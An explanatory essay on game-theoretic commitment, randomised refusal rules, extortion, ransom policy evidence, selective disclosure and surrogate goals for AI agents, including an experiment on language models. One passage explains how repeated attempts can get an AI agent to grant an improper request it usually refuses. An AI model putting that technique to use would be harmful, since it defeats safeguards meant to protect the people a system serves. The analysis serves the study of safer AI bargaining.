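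In other games, small errors in the follower's estimate can ruin the leader's plan. In one example, the leader takes an action with probability p. The leader's average payoff is p if the follower thinks this probability is at most one half, and −p if the follower thinks it is higher. A leader whose policy everyone can read chooses exactly one half and gets 0.5. If the follower instead estimates the probability from 101 past draws, the estimate is above one half 50 per cent of the time, so the leader averages 0. A longer record doesn't help, because a more accurate estimate is still equally likely to fall above or below one half.

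The leader can solve this by moving p away from the line. With p = 0.4 and 101 draws, the follower misjudges only about 2 per cent of the time, and the leader averages 0.38. With 10,001 draws, the leader can raise p to 0.49 and average about 0.47. Muthukumar and Sahai show that this works for a wide range of games, with a safety margin that shrinks as the record grows. They also show that a leader can gain very little from the follower's misreadings in the long run.

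The air marshals' schedule needs the same margin. If marshals are on flight 1 just under half the time, an attacker who slightly overestimates that share will strike flight 2, and the defender will get about −2.5 instead of 9.5. In such games the leader benefits from publishing its exact probabilities, as long as the follower can check them. A police force can't easily prove that it follows its published percentages, but anyone who can read a program's code can see how it turns a random number into an action.

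### Random choices by an AI agent

Language models usually act at random in this sense. The weights give each possible next word a probability, and the software that runs the model picks a word at random according to those probabilities. Someone with the weights can work out the probabilities but can't necessarily predict which word will be picked. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* distinguishes between a reader who learns only an agent's probabilities and one who can predict its action.

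The paper illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Bob sends a robot that plays each move with probability one third. Learning these probabilities doesn't help Alice, but predicting the robot's move lets her win every game. If Bob instead picks at random between a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, Alice wins every game even if she can learn only the probabilities, because each robot has only one move. Like the museum, Bob needs the random choice to happen after Alice has read the robot.

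Software often gets its random numbers from a seed, a starting value from which a fixed calculation produces the whole sequence. Anyone who knows the seed and the code can work out every draw in advance, so a published program needs a seed that readers can't see or guess. Even a secret seed doesn't help if every conversation uses the same one, because an attacker could send the live agent a message, see the answer, and know what the agent will do the next time it receives that message.

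Repeated queries reveal the probabilities even if the seeds stay secret and change each time. If an agent does something 80 per cent of the time, the typical error in the estimate is 4 percentage points after 100 trials and 0.4 after 10,000. This is harmless if the designer chose probabilities that are safe to publish, but very harmful if the agent was relying on opponents not to know them.

Repeated attempts weaken a randomised commitment. A security game usually ends with one attack, but someone writing to an AI agent can often send a second message after the first fails. An agent that refuses an improper request 99 per cent of the time has about a 63 per cent chance of granting it at least once in 100 independent tries. If the agent draws once and keeps to the result, further tries gain nothing, but the first answer reveals the result. The agent therefore also needs to penalise each failed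 attempt, as a guard does by arresting the thief.

A secret draw can also hinder cooperation. In the paper's main example, Alice considers lending $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, each of them gains $20,000, and if it defects, it takes her money. She can pay $2,000 to analyse the robot first. If the analysis predicts the robot's action, there is an equilibrium in which both gain, much like the one between the saver and the company's AI system. If it reveals only the probability of each action, Bob can send a robot that cooperates five times out of six. Alice would then break even by lending, so she would still lend after the analysis, but she would lose the $2,000 she paid for it. She therefore never analyses the robot, Bob has no reason to send one that cooperates, and she doesn't lend.

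Alice can escape this if she can also choose a smaller deal that earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it doesn't. She prefers the smaller deal if the robot cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time. Bob does worse under that deal, so he has a reason to keep the robot more reliable than that. When the analysis is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which both profit, although Bob still sometimes sends a robot that always defects.

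Security games are a poorer model for an agent that faces threats. A guard in the right place stops the theft, but Bob's refusal to pay doesn't stop Alice from pressing her button. The basic security game also assumes that an attack will happen and models only where, whereas Bob mainly wants Alice not to threaten him. He could publish a probability of refusing and keep each draw secret, so that she can't tell when he would pay.

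But Bob would find it much harder than the guard to abide by the draw. In the museum's equilibrium, the guard is equally useful in either building, so he has no reason to ignore the draw. If Bob's draw tells him to refuse and Alice has already committed herself, obeying it costs him $10,000 and ignoring it costs him $1,000. Publishing his probabilities helps him only if he can't overrule the draw when the threat arrives.

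## Published rules for refusing demands

Bob can remove the temptation to overrule a draw by leaving the decision to a program he can't change. If he also publishes its code, he can choose the program's rule based on how it will affect people who read the code before deciding whether to threaten him.

### Never paying

The simplest rule is never to pay. If Alice reads it, believes it and wants only money, she has no reason to threaten Bob, and he doesn't need to know her exact costs or how much she plans to demand. As in the comparison with the program that tests threats, Bob benefits from the rule only if fewer than one Alice in ten would press the button regardless of what he published.

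Alice may also misread the code. Suppose she mistakes a program that never pays for one that always pays, or the reverse, with probability e, and threatens only programs she expects to pay. Never paying then costs Bob 10,000e on average, and always paying costs him 1,000(1 − e). Never paying is better only if e is below 1/11.

The rule fails completely if Alice gains enough from being seen to punish. Suppose pressing the button would frighten two onlookers into paying her $1,000 each. She would then gain $1,500 by ruining Bob, and his reputation for never paying might make him a better example to others. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, notes that kidnappers with many captives may kill some to make the others' families or employers pay sooner. Terrorists may also make demands that they expect a government to reject, so that they can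 blame it for the killing.

### Paying some of the time

Bob can deter a threatener who is only after money without refusing every time. If his program pays with probability p, Alice's threat earns her on average

1,000p − 500(1 − p) = 1,500p − 500.

This is negative if p is below one third, or below five sevenths if Bob has also committed himself to the counter-threat.

| Bob's published rule | Alice's average gain from a threat | Bob's average loss if she threatens anyway |
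|---|---|---|
| **Never pay** | −$500 | $10,000 |
| **Pay 30% of the time** | −$50 | $7,300 |
| **Pay 70% of the time, with the counter-threat** | −$50 | $4,000 |
| **Always pay** | +$1,000 | $1,000 |

The first three rules all deter an Alice who reads them and cares only about money, but Bob loses less under the second and third if Alice threatens regardless. Never paying beats always paying as long as fewer than 10 per cent of Alices threaten regardless. That limit rises to about 14 per cent if Bob pays 30 per cent of the time, and to 25 per cent if he uses the counter-threat and pays 70 per cent of the time.

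If Alice demands D and her threat costs C to carry out, Bob's probability of paying has to be below C/(C + D) for her to lose money on average. This limit falls as the demand rises. With a cost of $500, it is one half for a demand of $500, one fifth for $2,000 and one tenth for $4,500. If Bob paid 30 per cent of the time whatever the amount, Alice could demand $2,000 and gain $250 on average. The formula doesn't include the harm to Bob, so Alice can't raise her chance of being paid by threatening something worse, unless the worse threat also costs her more to carry out.

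Bob has to estimate Alice's cost of pressing the button, and overestimating it is more dangerous than underestimating it. If pressing costs her only $400, a program that pays 30 per cent of the time gives her an average profit of $20. Every Alice then has a reason to threaten Bob, and each threat costs him an average of $7,300. A program that pays 20 per cent of the time deters her as long as her cost is above $250, but it costs Bob an average of $900 more against each Alice who can't be deterred. If he knows nothing about her costs, never paying is safer. Bob also has to subtract from her cost any benefit she gets from being seen to punish. If her cost is $500 and that benefit is worth $200 to her, the highest payment probability that deters her falls from 33 to 23 per cent. If the benefit is worth more than $500, no payment probability will deter her.

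The randomised rule also works when Alice launches a simpler program that threatens everybody, which was one way to get past Bob's test. The rule depends on the demand and the cost, whoever or whatever makes the threat, so the simpler program also loses $50 on average. But Bob needs an exception for dangers that nobody created to influence him, such as a boulder rolling towards his car, and a threatener then gains by disguising a threat as one of these dangers.

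### Chicken and other games

In Chicken, a driver gains nothing by committing to go straight if the other driver swerves no more than three quarters of the time. Against a committed opponent, the other driver then averages at most 1.5, compared with 2 for always swerving, because at least one encounter in four ends in a crash.

Refusing to swerve for a bully just over a quarter of the time loses little if most bullies can read the rule. Suppose a share s of drivers will go straight regardless, and the others bully only if they expect to gain from it. A driver who follows this rule gets an average payoff of about 3 − 1.5s. A driver who always swerves gets 2, because everybody bullies that driver. Occasional refusal is therefore better than always swerving unless more than two thirds of drivers will go straight regardless. For refusing every time, the limit is one third.

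The more a crash hurts the bully, the less often the other driver has to risk one. If each driver lost 100 in a crash instead of ending up with 0, the other driver would only need to go straight one time in 104. Bob has to refuse two thirds of the time because Alice loses so little by pressing the button.

The same calculation works for any demand. Let Y be what the threatener gets if the target gives in, N what the threatener gets if the target refuses, and F what the threatener would get under fair play. The target should give in with a probability below (F − N)/(Y − N).

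| Demand | Y | N | F | Limit on giving in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice's threat** | 1,000 | −500 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Alice's threat, with the counter-threat** | 1,000 | −2,500 | 0 | 5/7 |
| **Going straight in Chicken** | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3/4 |
| **$6 of a $10 prize** | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5/6 |

The last row is the answer to a greedy demand that Yudkowsky gave in the debate about commitment races. In every row, the limit depends on what the target considers fair.

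### Different ideas of fairness

Yudkowsky had published an earlier version of the idea, without the random choice, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). It came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of safe AI. In his example, two programs that know each other's code play a Prisoner's Dilemma for four rounds. In each round, both programs get 3 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each program gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

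Suppose the opponent will cooperate in only three rounds, and only if the first program cooperates in all four. The first program would get 9 and the opponent 14. Although 9 is more than 8, Yudkowsky thinks the program should refuse, because otherwise everyone who reads its code will offer it only this deal.

The opponent, however, may honestly believe that 11 for the program and 13 for itself is fair. If the program accepts this, it rewards opponents for self-serving ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky suggests that the program could instead accept a deal of 10 for itself and 11 for the opponent. Both do better than 8, and the opponent gets less than the 12 it could have had from an equal split, so it gains nothing by insisting on its own standard. An agent can prepare a series of such deals, each worse for both sides than the last, and break off if the other side's demands are too extreme.

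A random choice has a similar effect when no intermediate deal is available. If the program accepts the split of 9 for itself and 14 for the opponent just under two thirds of the time, and otherwise both defect, the opponent averages just under 12 and the program about 8.7. A later post, *Cooperative Oracles*, generalises Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a set of outcomes that it doesn't consider exploitative.

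One commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed giving each player what the other considers that player's fair share. In the example, the program would get 11 and the opponent 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But the opponent would get 12 whatever it claimed was fair, so it could claim that the program deserved only 9, out of spite or to extract a concession. Another commenter argued that even a tiny penalty for departing from the fair split would give the opponent a reason not to do this.

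The penalty also fails if the other side can make up the loss elsewhere. Yudkowsky gives the example of a seller who responds to an unfairly low offer by selling only half as many paperclips at that price. The buyer can then get the other half at the same price from a shop next door that responds the same way. If a thousand shops run the same published program, a buyer can count on this.

### Who is threatening whom

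Yudkowsky's post assumes that some method of finding the fair outcome already exists, but not every method is safe to use against threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a forum post, starts from the CoCo value. This method maximises the players' combined payoff, then divides it according to how well each would do in a contest to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. Alice would press her button in that contest, because losing $500 to cost Bob $10,000 puts her $9,500 ahead. The CoCo value awards her half of that lead, so Bob would owe her $4,750. A program that used this standard would treat her demand for $1,000 as less than her fair share, and a more damaging button would entitle her to more.

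A standard that ignores such threats has to produce the same division whether or not the players own buttons that only destroy each other's money. Bob then owes Alice nothing, and F is zero, as in the table. Harm that depends on the other side's choice is harder to deal with. Alice's refusal to hand over her spare part also leaves Bob with nothing unless he pays, but a standard that ignored her refusal would give her no reason to sell.

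Suppose Dan's program treats Carla's demand for a $4,000 settlement as a threat. If her case is weak and suing would lose her $2,000 on average, the program can deter her by settling less than one third of the time. If her case is strong and she would sue anyway, refusing won't deter her, and it leaves Dan with an expected loss of $5,000 plus his own legal costs.

Even without any threats, two honest programs can waste a lot by disagreeing about what is fair. Suppose one proposes a division of $10 and the other accepts offers it considers unfair just often enough to make greed unprofitable. If the first thinks it deserves $6 and the second thinks an equal split is fair, they fail to reach a deal roughly one time in six. If each thinks it deserves $6, they fail one time in three, and if each wants $7, more than half the time. They could move their standards closer together after each failure,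 but an opponent who knew this would hold out for more.

### Evidence from kidnapping

Governments that promise never to pay ransoms provide the longest record of published refusal. The United States adopted its policy after March 1973, when terrorists in Khartoum took two American diplomats hostage and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon said publicly that the government would not give in to blackmail, and the kidnappers killed both diplomats hours later. Jenkins traces the policy to this reply and doesn't think anyone had compared the alternatives.

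He says the policy might not deter kidnappers because they may not know about it, believe it, or care. The American government secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to free hostages in Lebanon, and families and companies have often paid ransoms themselves. Some kidnappers want publicity, a shield against bombing, or concessions from another government. *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?* adds that kidnappers make no demand in a great many cases, and a rule about ransoms can't explain those cases.

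Raw kidnapping counts show no obvious benefit from refusing concessions. Jenkins counts 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in a public terrorism database, compared with 149 of Britons, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. The United States and Britain refuse concessions, while observers presume that France and Germany regularly pay. But these totals don't account for how many people from each country live or travel in dangerous places, or for how many Americans would have been kidnapped if Washington had paid.

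Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and modelled the number of kidnappings over time, allowing the underlying rate to change abruptly. They concluded that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more between 1978 and 2013.

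This is the best evidence that giving in invites more demands, but it isn't an experiment. A war can increase both kidnappings and ransom payments, and governments hide many of the payments they make. The study also measures the effect of kidnappers' successes, not the effect of announcing a policy.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The think tank's list covered 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had kidnapped since 2001. The policy did seem to affect whether hostages were freed. Jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33 per cent of the British and 25 per cent of the Americans. New America accepts that hostility to the United States explains part of this gap.

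The two studies can be combined in a rough calculation. Suppose a country that refuses to pay suffers 100 kidnappings, and the kidnappers free 25 per cent of the hostages. The other 75 die or remain captive. If paying increased kidnappings by 87 per cent, the highest of the estimates, there would be 187. With 81 per cent freed, about 36 hostages would die or remain captive. By this measure paying is better, and refusing would have to prevent about three quarters of kidnappings to match it. But if the country paid, 87 more people would be kidnapped, and the ransoms would finance other attacks. The calculation also attributes the whole difference in release rates to ransom policy, which certainly overstates the benefit of paying.

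A refusal can also send kidnappers to other victims. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas turned to companies, whose payments helped push demands from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A government can try to prevent this by forbidding everyone to pay. Italy and Colombia banned payments for a time, but Jenkins reports little apparent effect. He warns that a ban may lead people to negotiate in secret, and that many would find it repugnant to prosecute a family for trying to save a relative. Britain has a narrower rule that, according to *Four Myths About Ransoms*, stops insurers from reimbursing ransoms paid to terrorists.

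Jenkins found that kidnapping declined mainly where the authorities caught the kidnappers or destroyed their organisations. In the United States, families routinely paid criminal kidnappers, but the high risk of arrest and severe punishment kept such crimes uncommon. An arrest is just as bad for the kidnapper if the family has paid, whereas Alice bears the $500 cost in her calculation only if Bob refuses.

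## Choosing what to reveal

A published refusal deters Alice only if she can check that Bob's program will follow it. If Bob publishes all the code to convince her, she can also read its other contents, including how much the program would pay to settle an honest dispute. He would therefore rather show her only the refusal.

### Who gains from reading what

Different readers gain from different parts of a program:

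| Property | Gain to an honest partner | Gain to an extortionist or exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates with those who cooperate** | Can deal with the program safely | None, if the program never cooperates with defectors |
| **Refuses all threats** | Little | Only learns that a threat won't pay |
| **Never carries out threats** | Can ignore its threats | Need not fear retaliation |
| **Concession threshold** | Little | Knows how much to demand |
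| **Limit on reasoning** | Knows how simple its own code must be | Knows how complicated its own code must be |
| **Random seed** | Can check afterwards that the draws were honest | Can predict every draw |

An honest partner usually needs to know much less than an extortionist. DUPOC bases its whole decision on one statement, that the opponent will cooperate with it. An extortionist looking for the largest demand a program will accept has to know how the program would answer many demands.

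Bob can reassure others and keep his counter-threat by showing that his program harms others only after they have harmed him. If he published that it never carries out threats, he would lose the counter-threat. The counter-threat raises the chance of payment that Alice needs from one third to five sevenths.

Publishing the limit on reasoning is risky for CUPOD but not for DUPOC, which defects when its search fails. Publishing the seed is risky only before the draw. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes a cryptographic commitment, in which a sender sends a scrambled message that fixes a value without revealing it, then later reveals the value in a way that guarantees it is the original one. The museum could publish such a commitment to each night's draw and reveal the draw the next morning. Over a year, anyone could check that the guard spent about 80 per cent of nights with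 the better painting.

### Proving one property

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Bob could publish a cryptographic commitment to his code, then prove that the committed code has a certain property.

This works only if Bob's designer can prove the property. That is easy for a payment rule of a few lines and infeasible for a large language model, although a designer can put a small program in charge of the model's payments and prove things about that program. The property must also be stated exactly, as in "pays only the suppliers on a fixed list". "Refuses extortion" is not exact enough, because it leaves open how to tell a threat from a sale. Bob must also show that each decision came from the committed code, since he could otherwise commit to one program and run another.

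Even a perfect proof reveals the statement it proves. If Bob proves that his program never pays more than $3,000, Alice can't read the code, but she knows not to ask for more than that.

A trusted inspector could instead read everything and report one sentence. This works for properties that nobody can prove mathematically, but everyone has to trust the inspector's honesty and skill, and Bob must not change the program afterwards. The inspector also learns what extortionists want to know, and so becomes worth bribing or hacking.

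Test results are weaker evidence if Bob chooses which ones to show. Suppose his program breaks its promises in one test out of ten. It has about a 35 per cent chance of passing ten tests in a row, but if Bob secretly runs ten such series, he has about a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one clean series to publish. Announcing one series beforehand may not solve the problem. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, 2026) study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more. If the sender could gain by showing only some of the extra results, and the audience is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, the sender loses the full benefit of the public commitment.

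### What silence reveals

Readers can also draw conclusions from what an agent declines to prove. Suppose borrowers repay 90, 70 or 50 per cent of the time and can prove it. The 90 per cent group does so. Lenders then assume that anyone who offers no proof repays at most 70 per cent of the time, so the 70 per cent group proves its rate too, and lenders conclude that the remaining borrowers repay 50 per cent of the time. Economists call this unravelling.

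Unravelling can hurt agents that would pay an extortionist. In the model where targets' concession thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, a threat costs 300 to make and another 100 to carry out, so no blind threat is worth making. If every target with a threshold below 300 proves this to protect itself, the silent targets must have thresholds between 300 and 1,000, and a blind demand of 450 earns an average profit of about 32 from them. A target that would pay up to 900 now faces a demand for 450, although it has revealed nothing. It still does better to stay silent than to show its threshold and pay 900.

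*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about people who would be pushed to the worst terms they would accept if the other side knew everything about them. In some equilibria, they end up worse off than if they had no evidence to show.

Silence is less revealing when it has an innocent explanation. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists cases where economists have found that unravelling fails, such as when proof is costly or when others aren't sure that the silent party could supply it. A company that never publishes its code therefore reveals less by its silence than one that publishes everything except the payment module.

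### Disclosure with conditions

Unravelling can also fail because proving one fact exposes another. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries that dispute a territory, where A doesn't know whether B's army is strong. Suppose the territory is worth 100, a war would cost each side 10, and B would win with a probability of 70 per cent if strong and 30 per cent if weak. A strong B expects 60 from a war and a weak B expects 20. If A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B is strong, it does best to offer B 20, which a weak B accepts and a strong B rejects by going to war.

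A strong B could prove its strength by letting in inspectors from A, but they would also find the weak point in its defences. If A then offered 60 and attacked the weak point, B would lose 30 in the attack and end up with 30. B does better by keeping the inspectors out and fighting.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by letting each side's program decide what to disclose after reading the other's program. B's program reveals everything, but only to a program that will divide the territory as agreed and leave the weak point alone. A strong B might then get 70 and A 30, which is 10 more for each than they would get from a war. A weak B would still get 20.

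Each program discloses only if the other will keep its side of the bargain, so each seems to need the other's answer first. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this endless regress much as Oesterheld's program does, by having every program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability. They link these random choices so that all the programs stop simulating each other at the same time. An opponent can gain slightly by cheating. If the probability is 1 per cent, the gain is at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

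Programs that read each other's code may also see private information in it. An agent can keep that information in a separate module and publish only the code that governs strategy. Bob's program could publish the rule "pay at most half the harm" while hiding its estimate of the harm. Alternatively, copies of the agents can read each other in full inside a sealed box and report back only their decisions. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other agent's program refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. The agents need no mediator, but they have to trust the box and know that the copies are accurate.

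DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no present AI system or human institution meets these conditions, and that agents trained by different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

Conditional disclosure doesn't stop extortion either. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem much like Tennenholtz's, and it still allows the equilibrium in which Bob pays Alice $9,999.

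### Surrogate goals

Bob can also reduce the harm from threats by changing his program's goals. Tobias Baumann proposed this in 2017 as "surrogate goals", and *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* explains how it works. Bob gives his program an extra goal, such as preventing Alice from burning $500 of her own money, and the program responds to a threat to burn the money exactly as it would to a threat to press the button. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the program refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

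Suppose the program pays her $1,000 in 80 per cent of cases, and she always carries out her threat after a refusal (Alice's result comes first):

| | Alice threatens to press the button | Alice threatens to burn $500 |
|---|---|---|
| **The program pays** | +1,000, −1,000 | +1,000, −1,000 |
| **The program refuses** | −500, −10,000 | −500, 0 |
| **Average** | +700, −2,800 | +700, −800 |

Bob saves $2,000 on average and Alice loses nothing, so she has no reason to resist the change. Bob doesn't have to estimate how likely she is to threaten him or how much she would accept to leave him alone, because the program carries over whatever it would have done anyway.

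The scheme depends on three conditions. Alice has to believe that the program cares equally about both losses. The program must concede as often and as much as before, because if it conceded less to the new threat, she would go back to the old one. And burning the money has to cost her the same as pressing the button.

Credibility is the hardest condition to meet, because Bob doesn't mind if Alice burns her money and would like his program to refuse when she threatens to. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) argue that showing others that a representative follows altered goals seems to require a lot of transparency about how it decides. They consider this unattainable when people make the decisions in their own minds. A program has an advantage because Bob only needs to prove that it gives the same answer to both threats, and he can keep the answer itself secret.

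Alice is also indifferent between the two threats, so she might still choose the harmful one. Bob can make the program pay slightly less often when she threatens the button, say 79 per cent of the time. She then averages $685 from threatening the button and prefers the harmless threat. But if she hasn't noticed the surrogate goal, Bob loses $90 more on average than before.

A more serious objection is that surrogate goals can encourage threats. Burning one's own money is less likely than ruining someone to lead to arrest or make enemies, so people who would never have pressed the button might try it. In the example, Bob is worse off if he receives more than three and a half times as many threats. The scheme also fails if Alice wants the harm itself, perhaps because she is a competitor or because ruining Bob would frighten others into paying.

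Bob can combine a surrogate goal with refusal. Suppose his program never pays when Alice threatens to press the button, and pays 30 per cent of the time when she makes the harmless threat to burn $500. She loses money on average either way, so if she only wants money she makes no threat. If she is going to threaten him regardless, she loses $50 on average with the harmless threat and $500 with the button. The harmless threat costs Bob $300 on average, compared with $7,300 under the same 30 per cent rule without a surrogate goal. Alice is no longer as well off as before, but Bob doesn't need her consent.

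### Language models with surrogate goals

*Implementing surrogate goals* tested whether language models can treat ordinary threats and threats to burn money alike. The researchers used 101 scenarios, which they generated with GPT-4 and then filtered and corrected by hand. Each scenario contains one threat of each kind, and the two are equally expensive. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the other version, it threatens to burn its own money.

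The researchers compared four methods. In the simplest, they explained surrogate goals in the prompt and asked the model to adopt one. In the second, they fine-tuned the model, training it further on examples. The third used three separate prompts: one to detect a threat to burn money, one to rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and one to answer the rewritten version. The fourth was the same, except that they fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

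Fine-tuning and the three-step methods matched the models' ordinary responses closely, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step methods probably work because the model that answers is never told that the threat is harmless. If it were told, it might be less likely to give in.

A surrogate goal could also distort decisions unrelated to threats, for instance by making an agent campaign against an artist who burns banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios without threats where the model could stop money from burning, the three-step method shifted its choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

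These results come from old models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers had to adjust the prompts to get a useful test. Without instructions, some models never gave in to threats, and others gave in to a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to a real one. The experiment doesn't show whether an extortionist would believe in the surrogate goal, because no agent in it chose which threat to make. An extortionist who read the three-step program might also look for harmless threats that the second step rewrites as terrible ones.

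### Improvements that need no agreement about the outcome

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) called safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. If two drivers in Chicken each expect the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin for the right of way. They can still agree on a change that improves every possible outcome.

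Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example with a version of Chicken in which Column can also concede. Conceding gives Row 8 and Column 0, so Column would never do it unprompted. The players sign a contract to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper, reveal them together, and then act as the contract prescribes for each result (Row's payoff comes first):

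| Choices | Original game | Game on paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only Row dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only Column dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For instance, if only Row writes "dare", Column concedes and Row pays Column 3 out of the 8. If both write it, a lottery decides whether they really crash or both swerve.

Each payoff in the new game is half the original plus 2.5, so the incentives are the same. In both games, a driver should swerve if the chance that the other dares is above one sixth. If the drivers play both games the same way, every result is at least as good for both of them in the new game as in the original. But they might play differently, because people might dare more often when the payoff from a crash is −2 instead of −9.

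The players don't have to read each other's decision procedures, because a court can check afterwards whether they kept to the contract. But both have to sign before they play, and Bob can't sign a contract with an extortionist he has never met. He can still give his program a surrogate goal, which needs no one's signature. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested randomly generated games and found that letting players pay each other made safe improvements considerably more common.

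### Programs that renegotiate

Programs that read each other can make such improvements without a contract. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first assistant's owner gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the other owner's payoffs are the reverse. Slot 3 gives each owner 1. If the assistants disagree, for example because each insists on its owner's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both owners get 0.

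A renegotiating program contains an ordinary program as its default. If the other program also renegotiates, it works out what the two defaults would do. If the defaults would clash and both programs accept the same better outcome, here slot 3, it plays that outcome. Otherwise it follows its default. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player does at least as well with renegotiation as without it, provided that others don't treat the program worse because of it.

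That proviso rules out the danger that renegotiation encourages both owners to insist. Suppose each owner chooses only between insisting and giving way. Without renegotiation, an owner who insists risks getting 0. If renegotiation leads every clash to slot 3, insisting brings 3 or 1 and giving way always brings 1, so both may as well insist. They then get 1 each, whereas if one had given way they would have got 3 and 1. The game on paper avoids this because it raises all the payoffs in proportion, while renegotiation raises only the payoffs from clashes.

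Players also have to agree on which improvement to accept, and that could restart the same argument. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on the other's code, and the programs choose from the overlap. Under similar assumptions, each player will accept enough outcomes to guarantee both players at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else. In the Chicken game with payoffs of 3, 4, 2 and 0, two such programs would replace a crash with at least 2 each, which is all the theory guarantees.

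Bob should be careful about renegotiating with Alice. Suppose his program refuses her threat 70 per cent of the time, which deters her because each refusal costs her $500. If the two programs renegotiated after a refusal so that she didn't press the button and lost nothing, Bob would avoid ruin, but her threat would earn $300 on average, giving her a reason to make it. A surrogate goal would also spare Bob that harm, but Alice would still lose $500 when he refused.
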